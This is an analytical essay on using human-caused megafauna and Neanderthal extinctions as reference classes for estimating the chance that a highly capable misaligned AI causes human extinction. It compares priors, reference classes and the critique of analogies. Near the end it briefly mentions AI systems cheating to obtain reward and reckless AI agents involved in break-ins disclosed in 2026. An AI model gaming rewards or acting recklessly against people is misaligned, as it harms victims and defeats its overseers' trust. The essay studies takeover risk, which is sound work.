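After people arrived, 67% of megafauna genera and 50% of megafauna species disappeared. But other apes and monkeys are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none has exterminated another species. The report therefore also divides the human figures by the number of great ape species and by the number of primate species. It includes animals that people have introduced to islands as well, since they too bring new abilities to a place.

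| Newly capable species | Share of other species lost |
|---|---|
| Humans | 50% of megafauna |
| Average great ape (8 species) | 6.25% of megafauna |
| Average primate (450 species) | 0.11% of megafauna |
| Predatory mammal introduced to an island | 0.58% of birds |
| Plant-eating mammal introduced to an island | 0% of birds |

The two means differ because these numbers span several orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean of the first three rows is about 19%, nearly all of it from the 50%. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, so very small numbers make it much lower. Freitas-Groff applies it to odds, which for the first three rows are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. Their product is about 1 to 13,500, and its cube root is about 1 to 24, or 4%.

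Estimates of zero widen the gap further. The 50-year estimates based on humans give half their weight to the assumption that an AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, and so would exterminate nothing in that time. These zeros halve an arithmetic mean but would reduce a geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each one with the next-lowest estimate, which is still tiny.

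The arithmetic mean seems the better summary because these rows represent competing views about what AI resembles. Someone who gave each of the first three a one-in-three chance of being right should expect a loss of about 19%. A geometric mean suits several rough measurements of the same quantity.

Dividing by 8 or 450 changes the estimate more than the choice of mean does. The division makes sense if the question is what happens whenever a cleverer species appears. Freitas-Groff quotes a remark from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in their hands. But P4 is about an AI that already has an overwhelming advantage. Chimpanzees never had one, so they are poor evidence about agents that do. They are better evidence about whether greater intelligence leads to such an advantage.

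Across all the classes, the priors for human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. The means are higher for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, at about 16% to 26%. That share includes resources AGI would use as people wish, so it isn't an estimate of AI takeover.

Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise that depends on subjective judgements, and warns readers not to treat the priors as final. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the two means, 6.69% and 0.524% in its summary but 8.24% and 0.907% in its detailed section. Freitas-Groff thinks the species estimates could be too high as a guide to AI, because people may get to design AGI, but leans towards too low, partly because an AGI might improve itself.

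### Which species to count

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of megaherbivores, of which 46 died out. If people caused every loss, the frequency of human-caused extinction in this class is 81%. Someone who gives even odds that people were responsible would halve this to about 40%.

The result is very different when mammals of all sizes are counted. The American Society of Mammalogists' *Mammal Diversity Database* (2026) lists 6,904 species, including 113 that have died out since about 1500. Adding the 161 large mammals lost in the late Quaternary brings the total to a little over 7,000. That is a loss of about 2.3%, not counting the 113 more recent extinctions.

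| Class | Share lost | With an even chance that people were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Megaherbivores | 81% | 40% |
| Mammals of 45–100 kg | about 33% | about 17% |
| Large-mammal genera in Africa | 21% | 10% |
| All mammals | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Counting all mammals instead of only megaherbivores cuts the frequency by a factor of 35. Doubt about the cause would cut it as much only for someone who put the chance that people were responsible below 3%. For most readers of the evidence, then, the choice of reference class matters more than the dispute over causes.

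It is also easy to apply an extinction rate to the wrong group of animals. Steinhardt writes that about 34% of all mammals went extinct, which would be more than 2,300 species. That figure surely covers only large and medium-sized mammals, for which Freitas-Groff gives almost the same percentage.

It isn't obvious which class people belong in. Most adults weigh between 45 and 100 kg, which suggests a loss of about a third. People breed slowly, like elephants, but they are far more numerous and widespread than any megaherbivore was.

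The broadest class is a poor choice because the extinctions barely stand out in it. Steinhardt estimates that about 4% of species would normally die out over 40,000 years, so a loss of 2.3% would not look unusual, even allowing for small species that left no fossils. The extinctions were unusual in the size of the animals lost. Including insects would dilute the figure even more. A commenter on Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025) puts the number of insect species at perhaps a million, and notes that estimates for all life depend almost entirely on how people extrapolate from mammals and birds.

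The narrowest class, megaherbivores, has the opposite fault. They attract attention because so many of them died out, so choosing them tends to overstate the danger. A fair frequency is probably somewhere between the extremes, but the evidence doesn't show where.

The result also depends on what counts as a loss. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, no longer exists in the wild, but more than a billion cattle are alive today, so it is debatable whether to count it as extinct. Most of the surviving large mammals also declined steeply in prehistory. Someone worried about people declining in number or losing control could therefore calculate a much higher rate of loss from the same animals than someone worried only about extinction.

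### Many victims of one species

If the 57 megaherbivores were independent trials, the 46 extinctions among them would fix the frequency at 81% to within about ten percentage points. But if the human explanation is right, people were responsible each time. We therefore learn a lot about humans from these extinctions, but very little about how often a different capable agent, such as an AI, would cause similar harm.

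A simple rule, which Freitas-Groff applies to past inventions, shows how much difference this makes. The rule starts as if half a success and half a failure had already happened, then adds the real cases:

estimated chance = (successes + ½) ÷ (cases + 1)

To estimate the chance that an agent with a large advantage over other species will exterminate many of them, we can add 0.5 to the number of such agents that have done so, add 1 to the total number of such agents, and divide the first result by the second. With no cases, this gives 50%. If humans are the only case so far, the estimate for the next such agent is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, because humans did exterminate many species. If we wrongly counted 161 extinctions as 161 separate cases, we would get 161.5 ÷ 162, or 99.7%. Even the 75% estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption.

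The extinctions weren't independent of one another either. If sabre-toothed cats starved because hunters had killed their prey, the loss of predator and prey was one event.

Still, the human record is somewhat stronger evidence than a single observation. The first Americans, the Polynesians who settled New Zealand and the Russian fur traders had very different societies, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one culture. But they were all humans, with the same bodies and the same need for food. Their cases are good evidence about what another group of humans would do on another island, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do.

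Introductions of other animals to islands are more independent of one another than human arrivals are, and on average these animals do far less damage than humans did. Each predatory mammal in Freitas-Groff's table adds about 0.6 percentage points to a bird species' risk of extinction. Guam's brown tree snake was unusually destructive. The comparison suggests that humans were too, though rats and cats have nothing like the advantage that P4 describes.

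### Neanderthals

Another possible class is humanity's own relatives. Neanderthals were intelligent, made tools and lived in much the same way as the *Homo sapiens* who moved into their territory. If *Homo sapiens* ended the Neanderthals through competition, their extinction would be a closer precedent than that of the mammoths, because AI systems might also compete with people for land and energy rather than hunt them.

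The timing fits. According to Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, modern humans had spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. But the cause is unclear. The researchers sort the explanations into four groups, which can overlap:

- **Population.** Neanderthals were so few and isolated that inbreeding and bad luck finished them off.
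- **Environment.** Changes in climate or vegetation, or new diseases, killed them.
- **Competition.** *Homo sapiens* hunted better, ate a wider range of food or cooperated more effectively.
- **Interbreeding.** The much larger population of *Homo sapiens* absorbed them.

Amadei and colleagues built a mathematical model of the last explanation. In it, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children with them, and neither species has a survival advantage. Over 10,000 to 30,000 years, *Homo sapiens* genes replace nearly all the Neanderthal ones. The model shows only that this could have happened without competition. The replacement takes longer than the few thousand years between the spread of *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals' disappearance, so the explanation depends on earlier contact. There is genetic evidence of such contact more than 200,000 years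 ago.

Other evidence suggests that the Neanderthals were already vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that their range shrank and then expanded again from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, which left the last Neanderthals genetically very similar to one another. This could be a sign of weakness, or it could show that they were able to recover from a crisis when they had Europe to themselves. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the Neanderthal population fell although the area of suitable territory stayed the same or grew. It reports no solid evidence of direct fighting with *Homo sapiens*, but adds that the newcomers' presence alone might have kept Neanderthals out of the best places.

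Researchers don't know roughly how many Neanderthals there were. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* cites genetic estimates from 5,000 to 150,000 for their whole population. They might have died out without any outside pressure if there were only about 5,000 of them, but that is harder to believe if there were closer to 150,000.

The Neanderthals can't give us a useful frequency. Many of the dozen or so human-like species died out before *Homo sapiens* existed. If people wiped out only the Neanderthals, the frequency is about one in twelve, or 8%, and if they wiped out none, it is zero. Raemon, who thinks people probably killed off the mammoths, calls the Neanderthal case ambiguous because *Homo sapiens* may simply have had more surviving children.

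Interbreeding makes the comparison with AI weaker still. Many people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors, so part of the Neanderthal population survived by joining ours. If absorption was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, it has no close counterpart among the ways AI might harm people, because people and AI systems can't have children together. The disappearance would illustrate how one intelligent species can displace another without hunting it if competition was the main cause, but nobody can yet show that it was.

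### The case against analogies

Some critics think that arguments about AI should not rely on comparisons like these. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, has argued that people often mistake analogies for arguments and choose the ones that create the mood they want. When one AI researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might maul its owner when it grows up, Barnett asked why a golden retriever wasn't an equally good comparison.

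Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, extended the criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object that it supports its case with parables instead of testable predictions. For example, the book compares AI training with evolution, which gave people tastes nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like growing up in a culture, whose values a child usually absorbs. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and were answering critics who say its work will destroy the world.

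The megafauna example can also be criticized as cherry-picked. Svenning's review reports that Europe's beavers have increased more than 160-fold since the 1960s, and its wolves about 19-fold, largely because people have become more tolerant of them. People now have a far greater advantage over beavers than they once had over mammoths. Someone who wanted a reassuring comparison could choose the beaver, and could find plenty of others.

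The best defence of analogies is that they need only match in the respects that matter. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than good. That argument isn't weakened by the fact that AI can't be smoked. Likewise, the comparison with human hunters depends on whether an AI would have an overwhelming advantage, little restraint and no concern for people, not on whether it would have spears. Stating these conditions lets critics dispute them directly. It also makes the beaver useful evidence rather than a rival analogy, because the beaver's case shows what happens when the stronger party is restrained or cares.

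Analogies would also be hard to replace. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so every forecast about one is based on experience of something else. Barnett and colleagues themselves compare future AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world.

Their demand for evidence is still reasonable. Researchers can test P1 and P2 with bones, dates and DNA, but these can't show whether an AI would disregard people, so only evidence about AI can support P4. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as cheating to obtain a reward. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are such precedents, and they had real victims. By this standard, people now have more reason to worry about reckless AI agents than they did when the essay appeared,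 although none of the incidents came close to threatening human survival.

### From a frequency to a forecast

Even a reliable frequency would be only part of a forecast, because it would apply only to an AI like the one in P4. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that such an AI will exist this century, and a 30% chance that it would then cause human extinction. The total risk from this source is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If the megafauna extinctions led this person to raise the second figure to 50%, the total would rise to 5%. Even raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 10%. The extinctions don't affect the first figure, though evidence about how developers train and control AI could change it.

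The second figure should change most for someone who assumed that an AI without malice would be harmless. That person might have put it close to zero, and the moa alone are a good reason to raise it. Greenblatt, among others, has already allowed for indifference. He gives a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, which is well inside the range of 2.3% to 81% derived from different classes of mammals. A range that wide gives him little reason to change his estimate.
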